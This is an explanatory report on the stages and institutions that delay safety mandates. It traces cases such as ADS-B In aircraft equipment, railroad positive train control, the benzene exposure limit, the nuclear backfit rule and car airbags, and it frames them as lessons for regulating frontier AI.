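# Why known safety practices take so long to become mandatory, and what this means for frontier AI

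## From a known practice to a legal requirement: the stages and the people who decide

Safety regulation requires firms to build, test or operate things in ways that reduce harm. Often, engineers or accident investigators identify a device or procedure that would prevent deaths and some firms adopt it, but years or decades pass before the law requires the rest to do the same. Lawmakers now face the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to decide which of developers' voluntary practices the law should require, and how soon.

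A known safety practice is a device, procedure or test that a competent body has recommended because evidence or expert judgement indicates that it reduces harm. A mandate is a legal duty to follow a practice, with a penalty for not doing so. The delay is the time from the first official recommendation to full compliance with the mandate.

A current case from American aviation illustrates these terms. Aircraft use a system called ADS-B to report their positions by radio. "ADS-B Out" equipment broadcasts an aircraft's own position, and "ADS-B In" equipment receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilots. Aircraft in crowded US airspace must carry ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In, according to the Associated Press' *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, has since 2008 recommended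 requiring ADS-B In, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes aviation rules, has not adopted the recommendation, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that on 17 November 2026 the leaders of the two responsible congressional committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In. They had not settled what to require of military aircraft, and the agreement was not yet law.

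### Three senses of "known"

Calling a practice "known" can mean that experts agree it works, that some firms already use it, or that someone has measured its effect on harm. Expert agreement is the easiest to put a date on, because it usually leads to a published recommendation. Existing use is good evidence that a practice is feasible and gives some idea of what it costs, but firms can adopt useless procedures as readily as useful ones. Measurement gives the strongest evidence but is often the hardest to get, because it requires enough accidents with and without the practice to compare.

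ADS-B In is known in the first sense and partly in the second, since portable receivers exist and one of the bills before Congress would accept them. The evidence on the third is narrower than the public argument suggests. The NTSB found that the equipment would have given the jet's crew about one minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds, a figure that the president of the pilots' union cites in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. This finding comes from reconstructing a single accident, so although it makes a strong case about that night, it doesn't show how many collisions a year the equipment would prevent across the fleet.

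Much of the disagreement in Congress came from people using the word "known" differently. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, called ADS-B "an emerging technology" and pointed to technical barriers to fitting it in 5,500 commercial aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* countered that air traffic controllers in Bethel, Alaska, began using ADS-B in daily operations on 1 January 2001. But Graves granted in the same speech that the system could have prevented the accident. He doubted whether airlines could install it everywhere, and a recommendation from accident investigators does not resolve that.

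### The four intervals

The road from a working practice to universal compliance has four stretches. If *t*₁ to *t*₄ are their lengths, the total time is

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄.

The delay defined above is the sum of the last three terms, *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄. A recommendation is easier to date than the first demonstration that a practice works, which people can dispute for a long time.

| Interval | Begins with | Ends with | ADS-B In |
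|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | Demonstration | Official recommendation | 2001 to 2008, about 7 years |
| *t*₂ | Recommendation | Formal proposal or bill | 2008 to 2025, about 17 years |
| *t*₃ | Proposal or bill | Final rule or law | From 2025, unfinished |
| *t*₄ | Final rule or law | Full compliance | Not begun; the Senate bill's deadline is 31 December 2031 |

If Congress keeps the Senate's date and operators meet it, the delay will be about 23 years and the total about 30. The starting date of 2001 is for ADS-B as a whole, so *t*₁ is approximate. Most of the delay occurred in the second interval, before the Senate had a bill to vote on.

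A remedy for one interval may do nothing for another. A statutory deadline, a date set by the legislature for an agency to issue a rule or for firms to comply, can shorten *t*₃ and *t*₄, but it could not have shortened the 17 years in which no bill existed. There was also a long delay before the law on positive train control, a system that stops a train when its driver misses a signal. The NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) reported that more than 45 years had passed since the NTSB first recommended a forerunner of the system; only the last seven of those years followed the 2008 law.

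A statute often binds only the agency at first, because Congress orders a rule that the agency then has to write. In such cases the third interval (*t*₃) ends, and the fourth begins, when the rule is final. Both of the ADS-B bills are of this kind. The Senate's ROTOR Act would order the FAA to issue a final rule requiring ADS-B In on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. The House's ALERT Act would direct the FAA to begin a negotiated rulemaking, in which the affected parties help draft the proposal, and would leave room for alternative equipment. Much of the third interval could therefore remain after Congress passes either bill.

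### Who decides in the United States

The first official body to recommend a practice often has no power to require it. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious ones on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the regulator without working for it. That independence comes without the power to make its findings binding. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and to adopt it in full, adopt it in part or refuse it. The Secretary must give a proposed timetable for adoption or detailed reasons for refusal, and the public can read both. If the Secretary refuses or a timetable slips, the NTSB can publish its objections and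 lobby. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported it doing so in July 2026. That week, its chairwoman insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that all 50 recommendations from the Washington collision had to be carried out to prevent another.

Unlike investigators, agencies such as the FAA can issue binding rules. Congress delegates this power to them largely because they have the technical expertise to settle details, and a valid rule binds firms and courts as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the default procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, considers them, and issues a final rule that takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. In principle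 this could take months, but the workplace safety agency, OSHA, needed more than seven years on average for the standards it issued between 1981 and 2010, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

Since 1981, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has reviewed most agencies' important rules before publication, first as proposals and again in final form. For rules with large economic effects, the agency must also produce a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of the harm prevented with the cost of the rule, and must show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA checks the quality of that analysis. It also checks whether the rule fits the President's policy and invites other departments to comment. President Trump has added a budget for regulation and a "ten-for-one" rule for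 new regulations.

Congress can step in at any point. It can order an agency to issue a rule, forbid it to spend money on one, or overturn a finished rule with a fast-track resolution. Its own procedures can also block a bill that most members support. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. In February 2026 House leaders brought it up under a shortcut that limits debate, bars amendments and needs two-thirds of those voting. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* gives the count as 264 to 133, one vote short, though well above the simple majority needed under ordinary rules. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support because of what the bill would require of military aircraft. The House later passed the ALERT Act instead, and the two chambers spent much of 2026 reconciling the texts.

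Courts come last. A judge may strike down a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority, violates a constitutional right or was issued without a required procedure. A judge may also compel an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. An agency that expects a challenge from industry has reason to spend longer building its record, so judicial review can lengthen the third interval even when nobody challenges the rule.

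### The British contrast

British workplace law, by contrast, can raise the legal minimum without a separate proposal or final rule for each practice. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 places general duties on employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), decides which standards satisfy that duty and calls them good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* tells inspectors to expect relevant good practice as a minimum. Good practice can come from an official code, a technical standard, a trade body's guidance, or an unwritten custom if it is well established in the industry. A practice that is known in the second sense, because competent firms already follow it, can therefore become the legal minimum for the rest.

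The burden of proof also shifts. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer accused of breaching such a duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, this means showing that the money, time or trouble required for further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, while the prosecution must still prove the other elements of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

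The American and British approaches differ in degree. American employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and OSHA used it in 2009 to cite a large retailer after holiday crowds crushed a worker to death. The British approach still requires the work that rulemaking does. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes good practice as the product of discussion with stakeholders aimed at consensus, and HSE must weigh costs and technical feasibility before it recognises a standard. An industry that wants to delay a standard can do so during this process. Firms with existing plant need to meet newer standards only so far as is reasonably practicable.

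### Four questions a practice must pass

Behind the different institutions lie four questions:

- May the agency require the practice under the law it has?
- Is the practice worth what it costs?
- Can the agency complete the procedure?
- Does anyone with power want the requirement now?

A "no" to any one of these questions usually stops a mandate, however good the evidence that the practice works. The answers also affect each other. A Congress that badly wants a rule can supply missing authority, set a deadline, or settle the question of cost by ordering the rule. With ADS-B In, members of the House objected on the second question, saying the equipment would be too expensive for airlines. The collision changed the answer to the fourth question for most of Congress but not for the Pentagon, and in February the Pentagon's "no" was enough to block the bill.

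### Why lists of slow cases mislead

Histories of regulatory delay tend to start with a disaster and work back to an ignored warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is an example. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the second volume, that every case in the first volume, published in 2001, was one where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Cases chosen this way help explain how delay happens, but they can't show how common it is because they exclude warnings that people acted on.

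This account leaves out practices that regulators adopt quickly. The NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* lists more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and gives the share closed with an acceptable outcome as 82 percent. That suggests recommendations are often adopted, but the figure is only a rough guide to regulators' speed, since it covers every kind of recipient and a recommendation can close acceptably after a very long wait. The Washington collision also led to some fast action. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace in March 2025, within two months of the accident, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The FAA has since moved to keep helicopters and planes apart around the airport and has stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other.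 These measures change how the government runs its own airspace, while ADS-B In requires new equipment in thousands of privately owned aircraft, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

Proposals that regulators were right to reject are also missing. Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite error, precautionary regulation that proved unnecessary, and accepted four of 88 alleged examples: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but this conclusion depends heavily on their definition. A case counted only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist, so a costly rule against a real but trivial risk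 would not qualify. They also excluded alarms on which no government acted, such as the claimed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Those are the interesting cases for a study of delay, because regulators resisted demands for action, and in the vaccine case they were right to do so.

Hindsight distorts judgments of past decisions. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency's editors asked contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", which is difficult once the outcome is known. In 2008 the FAA had a recommendation, one among many competing for the same staff and money. The accident was still 17 years away, so the FAA did not have the reconstruction that gave the jet's crew 19 seconds. On 30 September 2025 the NTSB had 1,143 recommendations open, 300 of them on aviation. Some will look obvious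 after the next accident, but it is hard to say now which ones.

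## Positive train control, 1969 to 2020: one requirement through every stage

Positive train control (PTC) has gone through all four intervals, while ADS-B In is still in the third. The NTSB first asked for a form of automatic train control in 1970, Congress required PTC in 2008, and the last railroads met the final deadline in December 2020.

### What the system does

PTC slows or stops a train when the engineer driving it fails to. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track and receives speed limits, signal indications, switch positions and the limits of where the train may go. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system*, the computer continuously calculates the train's braking distance from its speed and weight and the track's slope and curvature. If the train is about to exceed a limit, the computer warns the engineer. If the engineer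 does not respond in time, the computer applies the brakes, and nobody can release them until the train has stopped. Railroads keep their existing signals and dispatchers alongside PTC.

The law defines PTC by four kinds of accident it must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into a work zone, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. PTC does not protect trespassers or drivers at road crossings, who account for 95 percent of railroad deaths according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013). The accidents it prevents can be terrible but are rare, which weakened the economic case for it at every stage.

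Decades before 1969, the United States required an older form of automatic braking on some railroads, then let the mandate lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* describes a 1922 order by the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the railroads' regulator, requiring 49 railroads to install automatic stop or control devices on about 5,000 miles of track. A 1947 order required such devices or in-cab signals wherever trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more. But the equipment was expensive to maintain, and as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, the commission let railroads remove much of it.

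### From Darien to the list of most wanted improvements

On the evening of 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on on a single-track branch near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43, according to Progressive Railroading (2019). The branch had no automatic signals. The engineer of one train had a written order to pull into a siding and let the other pass, but he ran past the siding, and the trains met at about 30 miles per hour each.

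In *Penn Central Company Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which writes railroad safety rules, to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control". The request covered only places where passenger trains had to meet other trains, and applied only if a pending law gave the FRA more authority.

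Officials later called this the first PTC recommendation. Schanoes (2019), a retired railroad operations manager, disputes that in *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, pointing out that the NTSB asked for a study and did not mention speeding, switches or work zones. The FRA replied that the best system would cost too much and need too much installation, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as "acceptable action". Schanoes is right about the text, and his objection affects any measurement of the delay. According to the FRA's own history, the NTSB first requested a requirement in May 1987, after a freight train and a commuter train collided and 153 people were injured. It asked the FRA for standards that would make railroads install a system to keep trains apart. In September 1990 the NTSB put the subject on its first list of most wanted safety improvements.

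### Trials without a commitment

In the 1970s the railroads could hardly have paid for such a system. New highways had taken much of their traffic while regulators still controlled their prices and routes, and several went bankrupt. A 1980 law let them set most of their own prices and drop unprofitable lines. Cheaper electronics and digital radio arrived soon afterwards. In August 1985 executives of the Burlington Northern railroad approved a trial of a prototype in Minnesota (Cotey 2018, *PTC timeline*). Meanwhile, the industry's trade association was developing specifications for a similar system. Pilot versions of both worked fairly well, but railroads never deployed either widely, mainly because of cost.

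The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the mandate into effect, describes what the agency did in the meantime. In 1994 the agency told Congress that the safety benefits alone could not justify an immediate mandate, and it reached the same conclusion in its 1999 and 2004 reports. It spent about $40 million on prototypes instead, and in 2005 it issued a rule meant to make voluntary installation easier. In December 2006 it approved a system for 35 subdivisions of BNSF, the Burlington Northern's successor.

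The Los Angeles Times article *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* quotes Grady Cothen, then a senior FRA safety official, as saying that major railroads were willing to experiment but "didn't have a commitment to implement". An FRA study in the mid-1990s found that automatic control could prevent roughly seven deaths a year. Cothen and his colleagues argued that it would also save the railroads money, but the executives did not believe them. By the late 1990s the prospects looked so poor that the NTSB came close to dropping train control from its list.

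In 1998 the FRA told the NTSB it was also worried that the cost of train control could force commuter railroads to cut services. Some passengers would then drive instead, which is more dangerous.

The exception was the line between Boston and Washington, where Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, wanted to run trains at up to 150 miles per hour. In 1998 the FRA ordered every passenger and freight operator between New Haven and Boston to equip its locomotives, and Amtrak installed the system between 2000 and 2002. This was good evidence that the technology worked in daily service, but weaker evidence that it would work on the national freight network, where seven large companies and many small ones run trains over one another's tracks.

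### The bill and the Chatsworth collision

In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, went through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train. A tank car broke open, and the chlorine that escaped killed nine people. The accident was among the reasons for H.R. 2095, a rail safety bill that included a PTC mandate. Representative James Oberstar introduced the bill on 1 May 2007, the House passed its version that October, and the Senate passed an amended version on 1 August 2008.

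Six weeks later, on 12 September, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. According to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, the NTSB found that the engineer had missed the signal because he was texting, and that the lack of PTC contributed to the accident. The House approved a further amended bill on 24 September, the Senate agreed on 1 October, and President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the collision.

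The mandate became law 34 days after the Chatsworth collision, but Congress had already been working on the bill for 16 months, and the four largest freight railroads had already settled on the same supplier's core technology. The collision added urgency, which is the usual role of what political scientists call a focusing event. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the freight railroads' trade group, told the Los Angeles Times that proposals for a mandate "weren't going anywhere" in 2008 and that "Chatsworth changed everything". The newspaper also reported that industry opposition had held the bill up in the Senate. That fits the nine months after the House vote, but the Senate had passed its own version before the collision. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and bills often die at that point, so Rush may be right that this one would have failed without Chatsworth.

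The Act covered main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. It also covered the largest railroads' freight lines that carried at least five million gross tons a year and any amount of material that is poisonous to inhale, such as the chlorine at Graniteville. Railroads had until 16 April 2010 to submit plans and until 31 December 2015 to have the system running.

### A rule whose costs exceeded its benefits

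The FRA still had to write the detailed rule. It published a proposal in July 2009, took comments for 30 days and refused requests for more time because the railroads' plans were due the following April. The agency issued the final rule on 15 January 2010, 15 months after the Act, which was much faster than OSHA's average.

The FRA published the rule with an estimate of its costs and benefits over 20 years. The estimate valued each death the rule was expected to prevent at $6 million and discounted future sums at either 3 or 7 percent a year.

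| 20-year totals | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | $13.21 billion | $9.55 billion |
| Maintenance, as part of those costs | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| All safety benefits | $674 million | $440 million |
| Deaths avoided, as part of those benefits | $269 million | $176 million |
| Cost per dollar of safety benefit | about $20 | about $22 |

The value the FRA placed on a life cannot explain the gap between costs and benefits. If it had valued each death avoided at $60 million instead of $6 million, total benefits at the 3 percent discount rate would have been about $3.1 billion, only a third of its lowest cost estimate of $9.34 billion. GAO later found that some of the data in the analysis were up to ten years old. It had little confidence in the exact figures but agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits.

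The FRA left possible business gains out of its main estimate because nobody could say whether or when they would come. With better information on train positions, railroads might save fuel, run more trains and win freight from trucks, which would also reduce road deaths. The FRA calculated that such gains could bring benefits level with costs within 18 years at a 3 percent discount rate, or by the 24th year at 7 percent. GAO thought the FRA was right to exclude them. Most railroads were adding PTC on top of their existing signals, which was the quickest way to comply but unlikely to produce these gains without further investment.

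The FRA wrote that the rule's costs "would far exceed the benefits" but issued it anyway because, it said, it was "constrained by" the Act and had no latitude to do otherwise. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's review of regulations under President Obama, criticised Congress for requiring a system that could not pass a cost-benefit test and backed a narrower rule. The FRA did cut costs where it thought the Act allowed. For example, it let passenger railroads apply to exclude up to about 1,900 miles of track and relaxed the requirements on some freight lines with negligible risk.

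### Why the deadline moved from 2015 to 2020

By 2013 most railroads expected to miss the first deadline. PTC needed more than 20 major components, many of which did not exist when Congress passed the Act. Railroads had to equip about 18,000 locomotives and install 38,000 trackside units. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the trackside units and fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives. Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF told GAO that it would finish on time.

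Several problems held the work up at once:

- **Interoperability.** A locomotive had to work with the equipment of every railroad whose tracks it used, and 37 railroads came under the mandate. They had to test components together in the laboratory and then again in the field, where some behaved differently.
- **Radio spectrum and towers.** The freight railroads had secured most of the frequencies they needed, but commuter railroads had to buy theirs from existing holders and struggled to find enough in large cities. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission also asked railroads to stop building antenna towers that had not gone through environmental review, which included notice to Native American tribes. The parties did not settle on a procedure until May 2014.
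- **Money.** Commuter railroads depended on fares and public funds and faced a bill of at least $2 billion. Many of them also had to wait for the freight railroads or Amtrak to equip the lines they shared.
- **The regulator's staff.** The FRA had ten specialists and one supervisor to review the safety plans of all 37 railroads. Each plan ran to hundreds of pages and needed six to nine months.
- **Disputes over the rule.** The Association of American Railroads sued in July 2010 over how the FRA chose the lines that needed PTC. The settlement led to a revised rule in May 2012, so railroads were planning the installation while its extent was still changing.

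Cost also put train services at risk. Amtrak warned the FRA in 2009 that the cost could end passenger trains on lightly used lines in a dozen states, including Maine, Kansas and California. Commuter railroads had argued before the Act that a mandate might put some of them out of business. These warnings came from companies that wanted relief, but the FRA had raised the same concern in 1998. Its exemptions for lightly used passenger lines were partly a response to Amtrak.

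Some of the delay was avoidable. Sarah Feinberg, who took over the FRA in January 2015, recalled her safety chief telling her that no railroad would make the deadline and that the railroads weren't taking it seriously. In 2013, an FRA official had named BNSF, Amtrak, the Alaska Railroad and Metrolink as perhaps on schedule. The first three had begun work on PTC before the Act, and Metrolink had suffered the Chatsworth collision. This suggests that starting early made a large difference, although railroads that start early may also be the ones that find the work easier.

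In 2012 the FRA had asked Congress for the power to extend the deadline line by line, and GAO supported the request. By 2015 the Obama administration had decided not to ask for an extension on the railroads' behalf, so that Congress would have to take responsibility for one. In May of that year an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-per-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour and derailed, killing eight people. Amtrak was within weeks of activating train control on that track. The accident strengthened Feinberg's resolve, but in October Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018 for every railroad. It allowed up to two more years for any railroad that had by then installed all its equipment, acquired its spectrum and obtained FRA approval for a new schedule.

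In June 2018 PTC was running on 66 percent of the freight mileage that required it but only 2 percent of the passenger network. Federal aid to commuter railroads reached $3.4 billion by 2020, and the industry put the total cost of the system at about $14 billion. The railroads met the final deadline of 31 December 2020.

### The accidents and the years

When the work was complete, the NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents it had investigated that PTC could have prevented, from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The Belfer Center puts their combined toll at 305 deaths and 6,883 injuries. That is about six deaths a year, close to the FRA's estimate from the 1990s. The NTSB and the FRA therefore disagreed much less about the size of the harm than about whether preventing it was worth the cost.

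The count of 154 accidents overstates what earlier action could have achieved. Schanoes objects that civilians could not readily use satellite positioning until the 1990s, so a system that relied on it could not have prevented accidents in the 1970s. But some forms of train control need no satellites. Amtrak's system uses devices fixed in the track, and the automatic stops of the 1920s used only equipment beside the track and on the train. The track at Chatsworth had neither an automatic stop nor in-cab signals in 2008. Older technology could have reduced the risk of some of the 154 accidents, though at a cost that railroads and regulators had already rejected.

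The length of the delay depends on whether it starts in 1970, when the NTSB requested a feasibility study, or in 1987, when it requested a requirement.

| Interval | Starting in 1970 | Starting in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₁, demonstration to recommendation | At least 48 years, from the 1922 order | Under 2 years, from approval of the 1985 trial |
| *t*₂, recommendation to bill (May 2007) | 36.5 years | 20 years |
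| *t*₃, bill to final rule (January 2010) | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| *t*₄, final rule to full compliance (December 2020) | 11 years | 11 years |
| Delay, *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ | About 50 years | About 34 years |

The second interval was the longest part of the delay on either count, as it has been for ADS-B In. Its causes changed over time. Until the mid-1980s, the railroads had neither the money nor a practical modern system. By the early 2000s they had both, and the remaining obstacle was the FRA's finding that the benefits did not cover the costs. Further trials did little to change that finding because they hardly reduced the estimated cost of a national system.

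The third interval was short because Congress had already decided the question of cost and given the FRA a date to work to. Some of the time saved was probably added to the fourth interval, because railroads had to install components that suppliers were still developing, under a rule that the FRA was still revising. Five of the 11 years came after the original deadline.

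## The legal test: what an agency must show before it may require a practice

The FRA could issue a train control rule that cost about twenty times its safety benefit because Congress had ordered it to. Few agencies have such an order. An agency that wants to require a practice normally bears the burden of proof, so a firm that objects does not have to show that its present practice is safe. How much the agency must show depends on the statute it acts under.

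### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuels, solvents and detergents, and breathing it at high concentrations can cause leukaemia. In 1971 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, adopted a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. In 1976 its research arm called the link with leukaemia "conclusive" and recommended 1 ppm. OSHA issued that limit in February 1978, and the oil industry challenged it in court.

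Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, set out OSHA's reasoning. Benzene causes cancer, and nobody had proved any level of exposure safe. In such cases, OSHA's policy was to presume that every exposure carries some risk and to set the limit as low as industry could afford. On this reasoning, OSHA did not need evidence that exposure to 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia, and it had very little. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers exposed to less than 10 ppm, compared with an expected 0.2, but all three had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA expected the limit to cost $266 million in equipment and roughly $200 million more in the first year.

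The Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. The statute defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment, and Stevens read "safe" as free from significant risk rather than all risk, since even driving a car carries some. OSHA therefore had to show that exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk, and that a lower limit would reduce it. Stevens gave only rough bounds for "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. He left the range between these examples, a factor of a million, to the agency's judgement.

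OSHA had argued that this burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that the agency could use the best available evidence, even if uncertain, and could err on the side of overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. It could also require medical testing of workers exposed below the limit to find out whether the limit was too high. Only two other justices joined the passage on the burden of proof, but OSHA later applied the significant-risk test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance of workers in cottonseed oil mills, partly to gather the evidence needed to estimate the risk accurately. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower limits on the dust.

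The ruling delayed the lower benzene limit by years. Unions went to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. In its 1986 opinion, *In re United Steelworkers of America*, the court described it as undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks. OSHA issued a new rule in 1987 with a limit of 1 ppm.

### The nuclear backfit rule

Companies that want to run a nuclear reactor must first satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it will be safe. Once the plant has its licence, much of the burden moves to the NRC. A "backfit" is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule, or from a new interpretation of an old one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* gives the test, which works in this order:

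1. If the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its owner's written commitments, the NRC can require it without a cost-benefit analysis.
2. If the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the NRC must require it. Cost can affect how the plant reaches that level of protection, but not whether it has to. The NRC can also redefine what level is adequate.
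3. For any other change, the NRC must find that it would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that this gain justifies the cost to the plant.

The analysis for the third step covers the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, installation costs, output lost while the plant is shut, and NRC staff time. It also covers any hazard from making the plant more complicated to run, because an added safety system can fail or confuse operators.

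An improvement can fail this test if its gain is too small, even when it is cheap, or if it costs too much for even a large gain to justify. Judging by the FRA's figures, positive train control would have failed on cost unless the regulator had declared that railroads without it were not adequately safe. A regulator may be reluctant to say that about plants it has licensed. But it is reasonable for the rule to protect reactor owners, who have spent a great deal of money on designs the NRC approved and cannot cheaply start again whenever the NRC's staff change their minds.

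The NRC is now rewriting the regulations that include this rule. According to the NRC, a May 2025 executive order called for a wholesale revision within 18 months, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page proposal covering reactor licensing.

### Reasons on the record

Even when an agency has the authority and the evidence, a court can set its rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Justice White (1983) gave the now-standard account of this test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*. Judges may not substitute their own view of the best policy for the agency's, but the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

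A rule normally fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert opinion.

The agency must give its reasons when it makes the decision. Its lawyers cannot offer better ones later in court, so its staff have to anticipate every serious objection before they publish the decision. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule, which proved decisive for airbags.

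### Airbags, 1969 to 1998

The Department of Transportation required seatbelts in new cars from 1967, but too few people wore them. On 2 July 1969 it published its first notice on "passive restraints", devices that protect people without their having to do anything. The two devices were the airbag and an automatic belt, attached to the door, that closed around the occupant.

The department's road safety agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent two years dealing with objections before issuing a final standard in July 1971. A 1972 amendment required full passive protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after 15 August 1975. Carmakers sued, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the evidence supported passive restraints. But it found that the standard's specification for crash-test dummies did not meet the statute's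 requirement to be "objective", and sent that part back to the agency. Carmakers may also have lobbied the White House. In *Deflating the Airbag*, the safety campaigner Ralph Nader attributed the removal of Transportation Secretary John Volpe, who supported airbags, partly to Henry Ford's complaints to President Nixon and his aides.

Until the 1975 deadline, carmakers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the belts were fastened. Most did, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned standards based on the interlock and gave itself the power to veto any future standard that required more than seatbelts.

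In 1975 NHTSA moved the deadline for passive restraints to August 1976. In June 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman proposed extending it another year and called a public hearing for August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 1976). In December he suspended the requirement. He found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but feared that the public would reject them as it had rejected the interlock, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive restraints in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, a figure it lowered to 9,000 in 1980. A federal appeals court upheld the new rule, and Congress did not use its veto.

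In February 1981, a month after President Reagan took office, Transportation Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the rulemaking, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA repealed the rule later that year without claiming that the technology had failed. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost of about $1 billion, and NHTSA said it could not reliably predict a rise of even five.

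State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of insurers challenged the repeal. In June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If people were going to detach the belts, the obvious response was to stop accepting those belts and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. White pointed out that the agency had not written a single sentence about that option. The justices split five to four on the belts themselves. The majority thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Because an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, they reasoned, people who wear belts only sometimes would probably wear them more. Justice Rehnquist and three others found the agency's doubts adequately explained.

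The carmakers' association had argued that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a refusal to regulate. White disagreed, because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its earlier judgement. This makes the first rule requiring a known safety practice very important, since an agency can decline to issue it with relatively little explanation but must justify repealing it.

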